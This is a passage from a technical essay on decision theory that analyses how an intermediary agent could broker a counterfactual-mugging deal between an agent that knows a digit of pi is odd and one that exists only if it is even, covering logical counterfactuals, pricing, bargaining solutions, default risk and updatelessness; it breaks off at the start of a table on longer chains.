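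Schwarz, however, would probably not expect B to pay. He thinks that someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 would be insane to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. By the same reasoning, a B that already has $1,000 should keep it. But he adds that one can build agents that behave differently by giving them different desires. A person with enough pride would rather face ruin than submit to blackmail, and a B that took pride in settling its debts would pay C. C therefore needs to know both what B cares about and which decision theory it follows.

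Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks the problem is smaller than it looks. He distinguishes two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm". The phrase may mean whichever algorithm the agent happens to use, in which case the output could have been different because the agent might have used a different algorithm. A different output is impossible only if the phrase means one particular function. An agent needs this second reading only if it is certain which function it runs and would remain certain even while supposing a different output. Few people are in this position, but an AI system with access to its own source code might be.

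This helps with B's program but not with the digit. "The millionth digit of pi" refers to the same digit in every possible world, so there is no harmless reading on which it could have been even. C therefore also needs the other half of Kocurek's argument, that counterpossibles do not have to be trivial. Some philosophers account for non-trivial counterpossibles by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones, and others by extending causal models to include mathematical facts. Kocurek favours treating an impossible supposition as a change in what our words mean.

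For example, there is a number that agrees with pi at every decimal place except the millionth, where it has an even digit. If C reads "pi" as a name for that number, "the millionth digit of pi is even" becomes true and no contradiction follows. C can then ask what B would do, and B's willingness to pay $600 doesn't depend on the other properties of pi. Kocurek answers the worry about incoherent probabilities similarly. Words inside the agent's supposition may change their meaning, while the theorist describing the agent keeps using the ordinary rules of logic and probability.

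He admits that this is not a complete theory, because a statement can be reinterpreted in a vast number of ways and people consider only a few reasonable ones. In C's case the reasonable reinterpretation seems fairly obvious. It should change the digit and as little else as possible. Whether that is enough depends on what B does with its proof.

### What happens when B checks its proof

Suppose that B's program acts on a single entry in its memory, which records the digit as even. C can find out what B would do by running the program with that entry filled in. The program will give the same result whether or not the entry is true, just as a calculator will work out the tax on an income nobody has earned, so C doesn't have to imagine anything impossible.

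A more careful B would check its proof line by line. C cannot give this B a proof that passes, because none exists. B will find the faulty step and may conclude that someone has tampered with its memory or that it is in a simulation. What it does next doesn't show what it would do with a sound proof. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* made essentially this objection to the whole problem. He argued that if the digit is odd, there is no answer to what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, because trying to verify it would have shown that it was odd. One could ask instead what the agent would do if its checking procedure malfunctioned, but then the agent has to doubt its own faculties.

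Another commenter suggested getting round this by examining parts of the agent's program separately. One part computes the digit, and another decides whether to pay, given the result. Omega can examine each on its own. C could do the same with B by switching off the part that checks the proof, entering "valid" in place of its result, and running the part that decides about the $600. Programmers routinely test one piece of a program this way.

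The method works as long as the two parts are separate. It becomes less reliable if B checks the digit in several ways, or if B's willingness to pay depends on details of the proof. C would then have to overrule B's reasoning in more and more places, and at some point it would no longer be predicting B. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break if it gave an output other than its real one, and how this would affect everything else. They have no satisfactory answer, and for a thoroughly suspicious B there may not be one. The best counterparty for such a chain is therefore an agent with a simple rule about paying its debts, which C can read without deceiving the agent.

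Reading the rule also spares C from simulating B in full, which, as with Omega, might bring B into existence.

C must also avoid making its models too realistic. If it tried to give its models of A and B real proofs of the digit's parity, it would succeed for A and fail for B. It would then know that the digit is odd and that B will never pay. C should therefore treat the two alike, assuming "odd" for A and "even" for B without trying to find out which is false.

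## Pricing the links: when the chain pays and how the gain is divided

Even if C can predict both of its partners, a deal is worth making only if there is a pair of prices at which A, B and C all expect to gain. The $300 and $600 used so far are one such pair. Many others also work, but under some conditions none do. The figures below are calculated from the example of a $1 payment and a $1,000 reward, assuming as before that utility is linear in dollars and that nothing is lost in transfers.

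### When some set of prices suits everyone

A gives up k and receives a, so it needs a ≥ k. B receives g and pays b, so it needs b ≤ g. If C pays only where A exists, it collects b with probability p and pays a with probability 1 − p. It therefore needs:

pb ≥ (1 − p)a

C does best when it pays A as little as A will accept, which is k, and charges B as much as B will bear, which is g. If C would lose money even at those prices, no others will help. The chain is therefore possible when:

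pg ≥ (1 − p)k

With k = 1 and g = 1,000, this holds if p is at least 1/1001. C can be almost certain that the digit is odd and still find the deal worthwhile, because the reward is much larger than the payment.

The condition is stricter if C can't tell the two worlds apart when it spends its money. It might, for instance, have to leave the money in a safe that only A could open, which wastes the money in the even world, where A doesn't exist. C then spends a in both worlds and needs pb ≥ a, which is possible only when pg ≥ k. In the example, p must be at least 1/1000.

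These thresholds are nearly equal because Omega asks for so little. If Omega asked for $900, a C that pays only where A exists would need a credence of about 47%, while a C that spends the money in both worlds would need 90%.

C must also allow for the chance that B, if real, would not pay. If C thinks a real B would pay with probability q, its condition becomes pqb ≥ (1 − p)a. The q that C needs therefore falls as A's pay falls. With p at one half and a fee of $600, cutting A's pay from $300 to $2 lowers the required q from one half to 1/300.

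### The match with an advance commitment

If a single agent facing the counterfactual mugging commits to paying before anyone has computed the digit, it gains g with probability p and loses k with probability 1 − p. It should therefore commit when pg ≥ (1 − p)k, which is also the condition for a chain in which C pays only where A exists.

The two conditions agree because both involve the same bet. If C paid A $1 and collected $1,000 from B, A and B would break even and C would be in the committing agent's position. Other prices divide the bet's value differently among the three without changing the total.

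The chain therefore leads an updating payer to do what C's prior recommends. A would refuse a direct request, but through the chain it pays the dollar exactly when an agent with C's credence would have committed to paying. This holds even if A has had the proof in memory from the start and so never had a chance to commit before knowing it.

But the deal depends on C's credence, not on what A once believed. Suppose A once thought the digit equally likely to be odd or even, and would have committed itself. If C has evidence that lowers its credence in "even" to 1 in 5,000, it will not hire A, and A will keep the dollar. The chain's outcome also differs from a single agent's if C has to spend its money in both worlds. With a $900 payment and a credence of one half, a single agent would commit itself, but C could not afford the deal.

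### Dividing the surplus

At C's credence of one half, the expected surplus is 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1 = $499.50. The prices a and b do not appear in this sum because they only move money between the three agents.

An equal split gives each agent an expected gain of $166.50. As C sees it, A has a 50% chance of existing and gaining a − 1, so a must be $334. B has a 50% chance of existing and gaining 1,000 − b, so b must be $667. C expects to gain 0.5 × 667 − 0.5 × 334, which is also $166.50.

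The prices that divide the gain equally depend on whose probabilities are used. A knows that it exists, so it would value its own gain at $333, and B would do the same. By their own estimates, each gets twice as much as C. Equalising the gains as each agent sees them would require prices of $250.75 and $750.25, and each agent would then expect to gain $249.75.

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, avoids this difficulty. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains, with each gain measured from what that party would get without a deal. Here every agent gets nothing without a deal, so the product is:

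(a − 1) × (1,000 − b) × 0.5(b − a)

The product of the gains is largest when a = 334 and b = 667. Now suppose that C objects to counting A's gain in full and multiplies it by one half, the chance that A exists. This halves the product at every pair of prices, so the same pair still gives the largest product. Halving B's gain makes no difference either. A and C will therefore arrive at the same prices even if A is certain that it exists and C gives it a 50% chance of existing.

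This indifference to scale is one of the axioms, or basic requirements, that single out Nash's solution. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists it with three others:

- The solution leaves no gain unclaimed.
- It does not depend on how one labels the parties.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the result.

Scale is ignored because a utility function has no natural unit. Multiplying it by 10 doesn't change the agent's preferences, so it shouldn't earn the agent a better deal. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) points out that one can divide each party's utility by the most that party could get. By that measure, each agent in the chain receives a third of its maximum. A and B each get $333 out of a possible $999, and C gets $166.50 out of a possible $499.50.

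The prices change with C's credence. If S is the surplus, Nash's solution sets a = k + S/(3(1 − p)) and b = g − S/(3p).

| C's credence that the digit is even | C pays A | B pays C | C's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | $4.03 | $699.67 | $3.00 |
| 1/10 | $37.70 | $669.67 | $33.03 |
| 1/2 | $334.00 | $667.00 | $166.50 |
| 9/10 | $3,000.67 | $666.70 | $299.97 |

B's fee hardly changes, but A's pay rises steeply. At a credence of 9/10, A gets three times the reward that Omega would give B. C can offer this because it expects to pay only one time in ten, but it must have the $3,000.67 available. If C had to spend its money in both worlds, A would earn only about $167 at a credence of one half, and B's fee would again be about $667.

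### Parties with different beliefs

A good joint plan requires valuing A's gain by A's beliefs and C's gain by C's beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two people with different beliefs and goals who build a machine to act for both of them. He asks what the machine must do for its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would look better to one person without looking worse to the other.

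In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that they will show green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

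Critch proves that a Pareto optimal machine must judge each person's benefit by that person's own beliefs. It must also adjust each person's weight in proportion to the probability that person gave to what the machine observes. When the cake looks red, Alice's weight grows to nine times Bob's. If the two had the same beliefs, the machine would maximise a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights.

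Alice and Bob both gain because each gives up cake in the case they think unlikely. In the chain, only C's promise to A has this advantage. Promising A a dollar in the odd world costs C 50 cents in expectation and is worth a dollar to A. But B's promise to pay C a dollar in the even world is worth only 50 cents to C, and it costs B the whole dollar. B would rather promise to pay in the odd world, which it thinks impossible, but B doesn't exist there to keep the promise.

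The theorem does not cover the whole chain. Critch assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its environment, and he warns that this assumption is inappropriate where others can copy or simulate the machine, as in problems like Newcomb's. Omega's predictions are such a case. Pareto optimality also does not fix a price, since a policy that serves only one party can be Pareto optimal.

Critch also does not claim that people ought to share control in this way. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he described such a machine as settling a small bet between its owners at every step, so that an owner with inaccurate beliefs steadily loses influence. He sees a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, since someone may agree to cooperate only because they are wrong about how things will go. C's loss of $334 to a partner that knew the digit all along may seem unfair, but C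 knows from the start that it will lose if A is the one that exists, and it has set its prices accordingly.

### What the intermediary's position is worth

An equal share for C may seem generous, since C neither gives Omega the dollar nor receives the reward. Roger Myerson's 1977 work on games in which only linked parties can cooperate offers a justification. It builds on the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join a group one at a time, taken over every possible order. In Myerson's version, members of the group can cooperate only if links within the group connect them.

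In the chain, A and B each have a link to C but none to each other. All three are needed to produce anything, so whoever joins last adds the whole $499.50. Each agent joins last in a third of the possible joining orders, so its average contribution, and therefore its share, is $166.50, the same as under Nash's solution. If A and B could deal directly, C would add nothing, and A and B would receive $249.75 each.

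Under Myerson's value, breaking a link also costs the two agents it connects the same amount. Without the link between A and C, for instance, each of them loses $166.50. But unlike Nash's solution, Myerson's value requires a common scale, because it adds gains together. Here that means weighting A's and B's dollars by C's credence.

C's position is much weaker if it has a rival. Suppose agent D has the same beliefs as C and links to both A and B. Under Myerson's value, C and D get about $41.63 each, while A and B get about $208.13 each. Competition may leave the intermediaries with even less. If C offers the equal split, D can offer A $400 and charge B $600. A and B both do better with D, which still expects to gain $100. C can undercut D in turn, and this can go on until the intermediary pays A as much as it collects from B and expects no gain.

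Treutlein calls a deal coalitionally stable if no group of parties could make a separate arrangement that leaves all its members better off. In his three-player example, Nash's solution fails this test. Two players could guarantee each other 5 units, but the solution gives them about 4.33 each and gives 5.67 to a third player who contributes little. With a single intermediary, any division that leaves no agent worse off is stable, since no smaller group can earn anything. When C and D compete, a division is stable only if both get nothing.

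If the rivals have different beliefs, the one most confident that the digit is even can offer A the most. If B pays a fee of $500, an intermediary with a credence of 50% can offer A at most $500, but one with a credence of 60% can offer up to $750. Since the digit is odd, A will end up working for the intermediary whose belief is least accurate.

### Choosing a division without discussing it

A, B and C have to arrive at the same prices separately, because they can't exchange offers as ordinary bargainers do. Treutlein studies a similar problem, in which agents in distant parts of a large universe cooperate because they reason alike, an idea proposed by Oesterheld. Treutlein's agents don't make offers either, but he still treats the situation as a bargaining problem because they have to select one compromise out of many. He also sees no principled distinction between this kind of cooperation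 and acausal trade by mutual simulation, since in both cases each agent tries to work out what the other will conclude.

To represent uncertainty, he gives every agent a type, which consists of its values and its circumstances. Agents know their own type but not the types of others. If there are n agents and all agents of a type act alike, the expected utility of an agent of type t is:

what it produces for itself + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × what an agent of type t′ produces for it

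Here p(t′ | t) is the credence an agent of type t has that any given other agent is of type t′, and the sum runs over all types. A type with zero credence adds nothing to the sum, which is why A has no use for B's promises. The model also allows benefits to run in a ring, as they do here. It assumes that everyone starts from a shared prior and updates on their own type. The chain fits this assumption because C's 50% would become A's certainty if C saw the proof.

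Treutlein also examines how the gains shrink as two types consider each other less likely. In one example, each type's utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. His formula gives a gain from trade of about 41% when each type's credence in the other is one half, and about 5% when it is one quarter. Armstrong had earlier called this effect a "double decrease". The gain falls more slowly if utility grows with the logarithm of resources and resources are vast.

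The chain's surplus is less sensitive to low credences than the surplus in the square-root example. When C's credence is low, the chain's surplus falls roughly in proportion to it, because A either gives its dollar or doesn't. Treutlein's agents in that example also give each other less as their credences fall.

Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise by rescaling everyone's utility function to a common standard and maximising the sum, because this can leave someone worse off than with no deal. He thinks Nash's solution could be a Schelling point, an option people expect one another to pick because it stands out. It follows from a few plausible axioms and also emerges from a model in which bargainers take turns making offers and risk a breakdown at each round. He found over ten times as many papers on it as on its main competitor, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, although he admits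 that Nash's fame may partly explain this.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. In the chain this leads to $334 and $667, as Nash's solution does, but the two differ if C has only $400. Nash's solution stays the same because $334 is still affordable. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution cuts A's pay to about $167 and B's fee to about $584, because the most A could hope for has fallen. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* relaxes Nash's axiom about removed options so that the result can respond to such shifts in bargaining power.

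Even agents that all favour Nash's solution could disagree about which version to use. Treutlein describes one by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten for bargainers with private information. It weights each type by its prior probability, so splitting one type into two identical ones doesn't change the result. On the usual view of the counterfactual mugging, A and B are a single agent in two possible situations. Each would then get half of C's weight, and the prices would be $250.75 and $750.25. Under this version, C's 50% matters after all, because it determines how much weight A and B get.

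### When the parties choose incompatible splits

Suppose C uses the weighted version while A and B use the plain one. C offers A $250.75, but A insists on $334. C also asks B for $750.25, but B will pay only $667. Both links fail, Omega predicts that A will keep its dollar, and the three lose the whole surplus, even though each used a reasonable method and all of them would have preferred many possible prices to no deal.

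The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes this danger in a research agenda. Two systems might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. A party that is known to back down invites others to demand more, even though dropping a demand on discovering a clash would seem safer. Likewise, if A would accept anything over $1, C has no reason to offer it more than $1.01.

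A can be flexible without being so easy to exploit. If it accepts $250.75 slightly less than 80% of the time, C gains nothing by offering that instead of the fair price of $334. At B's fee of $667, C would get $208.13 from the lower offer if A always accepted it. An 80% chance of that is worth $166.50, the same as C gets from the fair price. A would then lose only about a fifth of the deals it would lose by always refusing. This requires Omega to have some rule for rewarding an agent that chooses partly at random.

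The agenda concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The version best suited to the chain is a renegotiation program, which follows its original strategy unless that results in a clash with another renegotiation program. It then proposes an outcome that is better for everyone and accepts it if the other program has proposed the same one.

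For example, suppose A, B and C each demand 40% of the surplus, or $199.80. A asks for $400.60, and B will pay no more than $600.40. At those prices C would expect to gain only $99.90, so it withdraws. If all three programs had fallback prices of $334 and $667, each agent would get $166.50 instead of nothing. The agents don't need to contact each other, because each can read the fallback in the code it must already predict.

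According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, such methods do not require the parties to agree on what is fair, since each keeps its original demand. But the parties still have to choose the same improvement, so part of the problem remains. The agenda cites a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues that gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. In the example, an agent that conceded everything would be left with $99.90, so the equal fallback passes this test. The agenda also cites work by Macé and colleagues on a special class of renegotiation programs that partly solves the problem of choosing the same improvement.

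A fallback can also encourage A to demand more. If A knows that it will lose little in a clash, it may open by demanding $900. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to take part only if doing so gives the other side no incentive to raise its demands, but it has not settled how they would check this. C should therefore accept a fallback only if it predicts that A would have asked for the same amount without one.

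## Checking that the intermediary stays unsure or stays bound

A good price doesn't help A if C won't pay it. C offers A $300 only because it hopes to collect $600 from B. Once C learns that the digit is odd, it knows that B doesn't exist and that it won't get the $600, so it has no reason to pay A if it hasn't already. A already has the proof and can predict this, so it won't give Omega a dollar in return for a promise that C will break.

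C can't stay unsure just by not calculating the digit. It means to pay only where A exists, and A exists only if the digit is odd. If A turns up to collect the $300, C learns that the digit is odd.

### How much risk of default A can accept

Suppose that C will learn the digit and default with probability r, and will otherwise pay in full. If A gives Omega the dollar, it loses k and expects to receive (1 − r)a. It therefore accepts while:

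(1 − r)a ≥ k

With a = 300 and k = 1, this holds for any r up to 299/300. A can be 99% sure that C will cheat and still expect to make $2. But at r = 1 the promise is worthless no matter how large a is.

The margin is this wide only because Omega asks for so little. If Omega asked for $250, A would refuse once r rose above 1/6. A may also want more than a bare profit. If it insists on $300 on average, it must ask for $600 at r = 1/2 and $3,000 at r = 9/10. The expected payment stays the same, but C must have the larger sum available.

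An intermediate value of r is also hard to justify. If A can read C's program and follow it to the end, A knows whether C will default, so r is either 0 or 1. An intermediate value makes sense only if A can't tell how long C will think, or if C acts partly at random. An ordinary computer can work out the millionth digit of pi in seconds, so for a C that acts on whatever it learns, r is probably close to 1. The chain therefore works only if C never learns the digit or keeps its side of the deal even after learning it.

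### Keeping C ignorant

C stays ignorant only if the fact is too hard for C to compute, yet A must have a proof of it. Facts about prime factors can meet both conditions, because multiplying two large primes is easy but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. If the deal depended on the last digit of the smaller prime, A could know both primes and check the answer immediately, while C knew only the product and stayed unsure for years.

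But C may not be able to tell that a fact is this hard. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) models a counterfactual mugging in which the agent can find only short proofs, the predictor can find medium-length ones, and settling the logical coin takes a long proof. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. An agent that can't settle the coin also can't prove that the coin is hard, so for all it knows the answer is "just around the corner". Another commenter replies that the agent could use experience, or the assumptions cryptographers rely on, to guess that the coin is hard. A guess is enough for A, because A needs only an estimate of r.

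Pi is a particularly bad choice if C is powerful. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers a reasoner that learns by looking for simple patterns in what it sees. This reasoner will predict distant digits of pi correctly even if nobody has told it the axioms of arithmetic. It considers the true digit much more likely because a short program produces the digits of pi, while a string that matches pi for a long time and then differs takes longer to describe.

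C also has to pay A without finding out that A exists. A safe that only A can open would allow this, but C would spend the money in both worlds. C could instead give the money to a trustee with orders to return it if A hasn't collected it by a certain date. C would eventually learn the digit from whether the money came back, but by then it couldn't change its mind. This arrangement no longer relies on C's ignorance, because the trustee would pay A even if C learned the digit on the first day.

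### Holding C to its earlier policy

If C will keep its side of the bargain after learning the digit, it can learn whatever it likes. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this view in the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He argues that an updateless agent reacts to each discovery as its past self would have wanted, even if another reaction would now serve it better, so it has no reason to fear information and never needs to stay ignorant.

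*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which a fixed policy is valuable. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents because Bob will say one half. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for hiding every card.

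C is in the same position as Alice when she holds a low card. It could save $300 by defaulting in the odd world, but an intermediary that would default there has nothing to sell in the even world.

Not every rational agent will stick to such a policy. Participants in the discussion with Yudkowsky use a distinction from the philosophical literature between sophisticated and resolute choice. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and plans around it. As an intermediary, it would foresee that it would keep the $300, so it would promise A nothing. It would never break its word or act inconsistently, but it would be no use to B. A resolute agent makes a plan and carries it out. A needs a resolute C, or a sophisticated one that has already given the money to a trustee.

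### Is C being exploited?

Over 100 such problems with the digits evenly split between odd and even, a C that pays after seeing the proof gains $15,000 overall, even though in each odd case it gives $300 to a partner that knew the digit all along. If C were known to default whenever it learned that a digit was odd, it would gain nothing.

If x of the 100 digits are odd, C gains 60,000 − 900x dollars, so it makes money with 66 odd digits and loses money with 67. If all 100 are odd, it loses $30,000. Anyone who knows the digits and can choose which ones C deals in can therefore pick only odd ones and cause that loss.

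The comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness* contain a similar conclusion about Omega. When Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers rewards only if they are true, an agent shouldn't pay, even if it was unsure about each statement beforehand. Paying can be part of a profitable policy if Omega instead uses a fair process that is just as likely to pick true statements. C should therefore ask who chose the digit. Ideally, C would choose the digit's position itself, at random, before anyone knew what the deal would be about.

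A's superior knowledge matters less than it seems to, because A can't choose which side of a bet to offer. It exists only in the odd world, and C's prices already treat that world as a certain loss. Bettors are usually right to be wary of a bookmaker who knows more than they do, because the bookmaker can make that choice and profit from it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that such a bookmaker can take the bettors' money, and that it is questionable whether they should accept the bets at all.

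C could do even better by learning the digit before it chooses a policy. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) describes an agent that knows the relevant digit in advance. If the reward is in the real world, the agent adopts a policy of paying in the other case, which costs it almost nothing because that case will never arise. If the reward is in the unreal world, the agent refuses to pay. If C did this, it would collect $600 from every real counterparty and pay no one, gaining $30,000 over the same 100 digits.

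The trick works only if the predictor changes the digit and keeps C's policy fixed. A predictor that worked out what policy C would have adopted on finding the digit odd would foresee the refusal. In the example, the digit is odd, so an intermediary of this kind would never hire A. A therefore has to check both that C settled on its policy before learning the digit and that C will stick to it.

### Insurance that arrives too late

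Nobody can hold A to an earlier policy in this way, because A had its proof from the start. Armstrong argues generally that such an agent owes nothing to agents that do not exist. He argues against the pre-existence deal, an agreement among all possible agents that binds those who turn out to exist. Under it, agents would all act on one idealised set of terms and ignore that they, and not others, happened to exist.

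Armstrong thinks the resemblance between the case for these deals and the case for giving up causal decision theory is misleading. An agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem has a selfish reason to change, because it ends up richer if it turns itself into a one-boxer before Omega makes its prediction. An agent that first hears of a counterfactual mugging after losing the toss has no such reason.

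In his example of 17 × 19, the agent can commit only until it has worked out the product, and he thinks it should simply work it out. He adds that the same goes for non-mathematical questions that take a little thought, such as one about a favourite book.

An agent can't make a deal before it exists. Armstrong imagines Omega telling someone that there was a 50% chance they would have been born with radically different values, which they now find stupid. That person has no selfish reason to serve those values. If simulations of both possible people had negotiated before either existed, they would have gained from a deal, but the person who was actually born would not. Someone unsure whether they were the simulation might have reason to agree. Otherwise, the deal, which Armstrong calls "never-existence insurance", is unprofitable from the first moment of a person's existence.

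He also considers the reply that an ideal agent should accept such a deal for some more abstract reason. Even if that were true, an agent that hadn't accepted would never gain by changing its mind. Humans are not ideal agents of this kind, so neither they nor the agents they build need to accept.

The argument explains why A refuses B, but it doesn't give C a reason to refuse. C exists whether the digit is odd or even, so it is betting on a result it doesn't yet know rather than insuring itself against never having existed. But if C already knows that the digit is odd when it first hears of the arrangement, Armstrong's reasoning applies to it too, and it should decline.

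The multiplication example is more awkward, because C could compute the millionth digit of pi almost as easily as a person can multiply 17 by 19. But C has a reason to commit first that Armstrong's surprised agent lacks. C can expect to gain $150 if it commits before checking the digit, but nothing if A and Omega foresee that it will check and act on the answer. This fits Armstrong's view that an agent with advance warning should turn itself into one that pays.

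He allows an exception to his argument, since keeping to a pre-existence deal could become profitable again if a large network of agents had committed to the deal and to enforcing it. C resembles a very small network of this kind. It is real, and it gives A a selfish reason to do what a pre-existence deal would have required.

The resemblance doesn't go much further. Armstrong's enforcers are committed to the deal itself, but C only wants a fee. It will stop serving B if it loses confidence that B might exist or might pay. It also acts alone, so if it defaults, no other agent will step in. A wider network would be more reliable, but each member would still need some reason to keep enforcing the deal after learning which agents existed.

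### When C is A's earlier self

In one special case, C is an earlier agent that becomes A if it computes the digit and finds it odd, and B if it finds it even. There is then no reason to charge a fee or divide the surplus, since C is arranging its own future. C wants its successor to give Omega the dollar if the digit is odd. That policy is worth $499.50 in expectation, the same as when a single agent commits itself in advance.

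C could try to bribe its successor, A, but offering A $300 achieves nothing if A will inherit all of C's money. C has to make part of the inheritance conditional. It could lock $2 in a box that opens if the digit is even, or if the digit is odd and A has given Omega the dollar. If the digit is odd, A would then give up $1 to recover $2. The bribe costs C only the dollar, but the box must be able to check whether A paid, and A must be unable to break into it.

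If C can rewrite its own program, it can bind its successor directly, without a box. The successor gives Omega the dollar because it runs the program C left it. But C has to write that program without knowing everything its successor will know.

If C shares goals with A and B, the negotiation is easier, but the learning problem remains. Suppose all three want only to increase the same bank balance. B has no reason to cheat C, and nobody needs to haggle. But A has a proof that the $1,000 will never reach the account, so it would keep the dollar because it shares C's goal.

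Shared goals would be enough only if A also cared about worlds it knew to be impossible, in proportion to how likely C once thought they were. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this a "caring measure", which multiplies the probability of each world by its value, and expresses reservations about the idea. With such a measure, A would be updateless about the digit, so this amounts to binding the successor through what it cares about.

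If C can rewrite itself, binding is the best of these methods. Bribery is more useful if C can't rewrite itself or doesn't trust its own rewriting. Bribery is also the only method available if A is a stranger whose program C can't change.

### Binding a successor that knows more

Demski and Garrabrant list logical updatelessness, which means being updateless about mathematical facts as well as observations, as an open problem in decision theory. They note that following an earlier self's policy makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation, but a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

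*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why mathematical facts are harder to handle than coins. An agent that only has to wait for coins to land can start with a simple policy for what to do after each result, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. But an agent that learns mathematics becomes smarter, and its earlier self can't list everything it might prove. The earlier self has to hand control to a more powerful agent it doesn't understand, much as a person does when building a capable AI system.

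C's task is much easier than the general one because the digit can only be odd or even, and C needs only one rule, to pay A $300 if the digit is odd. The difficulty comes from discoveries it hasn't planned for. C should still be able to withdraw if it learns that B's program has a fault or that Omega chose only odd digits. It therefore has to ignore the digit while responding to related facts, which may be hard to separate from the digit.

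*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers a rough method that uses a logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly, uses the results to choose a policy, then runs the inductor for longer and does what the policy prescribes. In a counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, this agent learns to pay as long as the coin is too hard to compute at the early stage. The post calls this "just a dirty trick" because the method has no principled way to choose when the early stage should end. If the agent stops too soon, it chooses a policy while its beliefs are still chaotic, and if it waits too long, it already knows how the coin landed.

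For a digit of pi, it hardly matters when C stops calculating and fixes its policy, because its credence in "even" stays at about one half until it does the full calculation. *Two Types of Updatelessness* discusses a harder case, where the mugging depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits, B exists only if it is prime, and Omega asks A for $5. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, and at that credence the deal isn't worthwhile for C. If C notices that the number is odd, its credence doubles to about one in 115 and the deal becomes worthwhile. If it then finds that the number is divisible by 3, the deal is no longer worthwhile. C's decision therefore depends on how many quick tests it runs before it fixes its policy, and nobody has a rule for how many it should run.

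A commenter on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* warns that an AI system might give control to entities that we don't think exist if it ignores too much of what it learns, and might miss out on cooperation with distant agents if it ignores too little.

Demski and colleagues give the most developed recent account of when an agent should rely on its later self. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't choose to modify it. They prove that if an agent picks its whole policy at once, using its initial beliefs, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on how it behaves. If the agent makes its choices one at a time, the proof needs stronger assumptions. One is that the agent can accurately judge how good its best choice will be before it knows which choice that is, which they compare to knowing how good one's next chess move will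 be before finding it.

They call these results mathematical sketches and have no such theorem yet for an agent with realistic uncertainty about mathematics. The main obstacle is that such an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it is questionable whether the agent should follow commitments based on them. They would like the agent to act as though it had updated whenever that benefits it.

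Their example is a counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses, then asks for $10 if the real toss lands heads. Omega pays $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. *Doubts about Updatelessness* had argued for much the same rule, that an agent should learn everything that stays the same in the predictor's counterfactual before it chooses a policy.

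The rule can be worth a lot to C. Suppose C has a quick test that is right about a digit's parity nine times out of ten. If the other parties and Omega take the test result as given, C should hire A only when the test indicates "even". At the original prices, this raises C's expected gain from $150 to $255. But A will probably not be hired, because the digit is in fact odd and the test will probably indicate that. If Omega instead averages over the results the test might have given, C should ignore the test and hire A.

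One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* would rather give up logical updatelessness, and proposes that agents update on everything they compute but not on what they observe. Such an agent is never penalised for thinking clearly. It would do badly if counterfactual muggings about mathematics were common, but the commenter doubts they would be. The poster replies that similar situations could arise in bargaining, where agents might gain by refusing to learn what others have demanded. But he doesn't think updatelessness makes agreement easy, since agents with different initial beliefs may commit to incompatible demands.

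An intermediary that followed the commenter's rule would default as soon as it computed the digit. The commenter suggests that such an agent could still commit itself in another way, such as by making another agent. C could write a small program that holds $300, pays A if A gives Omega the dollar, and does no arithmetic. The author objects that C would have to do this before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be a bad one. That is a serious worry for an agent trying to settle its whole future in advance, but C only has to settle one payment that depends on one digit. It can study A, B and Omega for as long as it likes before it starts computing pi.

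## Extending the chain: more intermediaries and many absent agents

Every deal so far has gone through a single intermediary that thinks A and B might each exist. If there is no such agent, an intermediary can enlist another one, provided that each thinks the other might exist.

Suppose Omega's game depends on two digits of pi, both of which are in fact odd. Omega asks A for $1 if both digits are odd, and would give B $1,000 if both were even. A has proofs that both are odd, and B would have proofs that both are even. Two intermediaries between them each know the parity of only one digit. C1 has a proof that the first is odd, and C2 would have a proof that the second is even.

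| | A | C1 | C2 | B |
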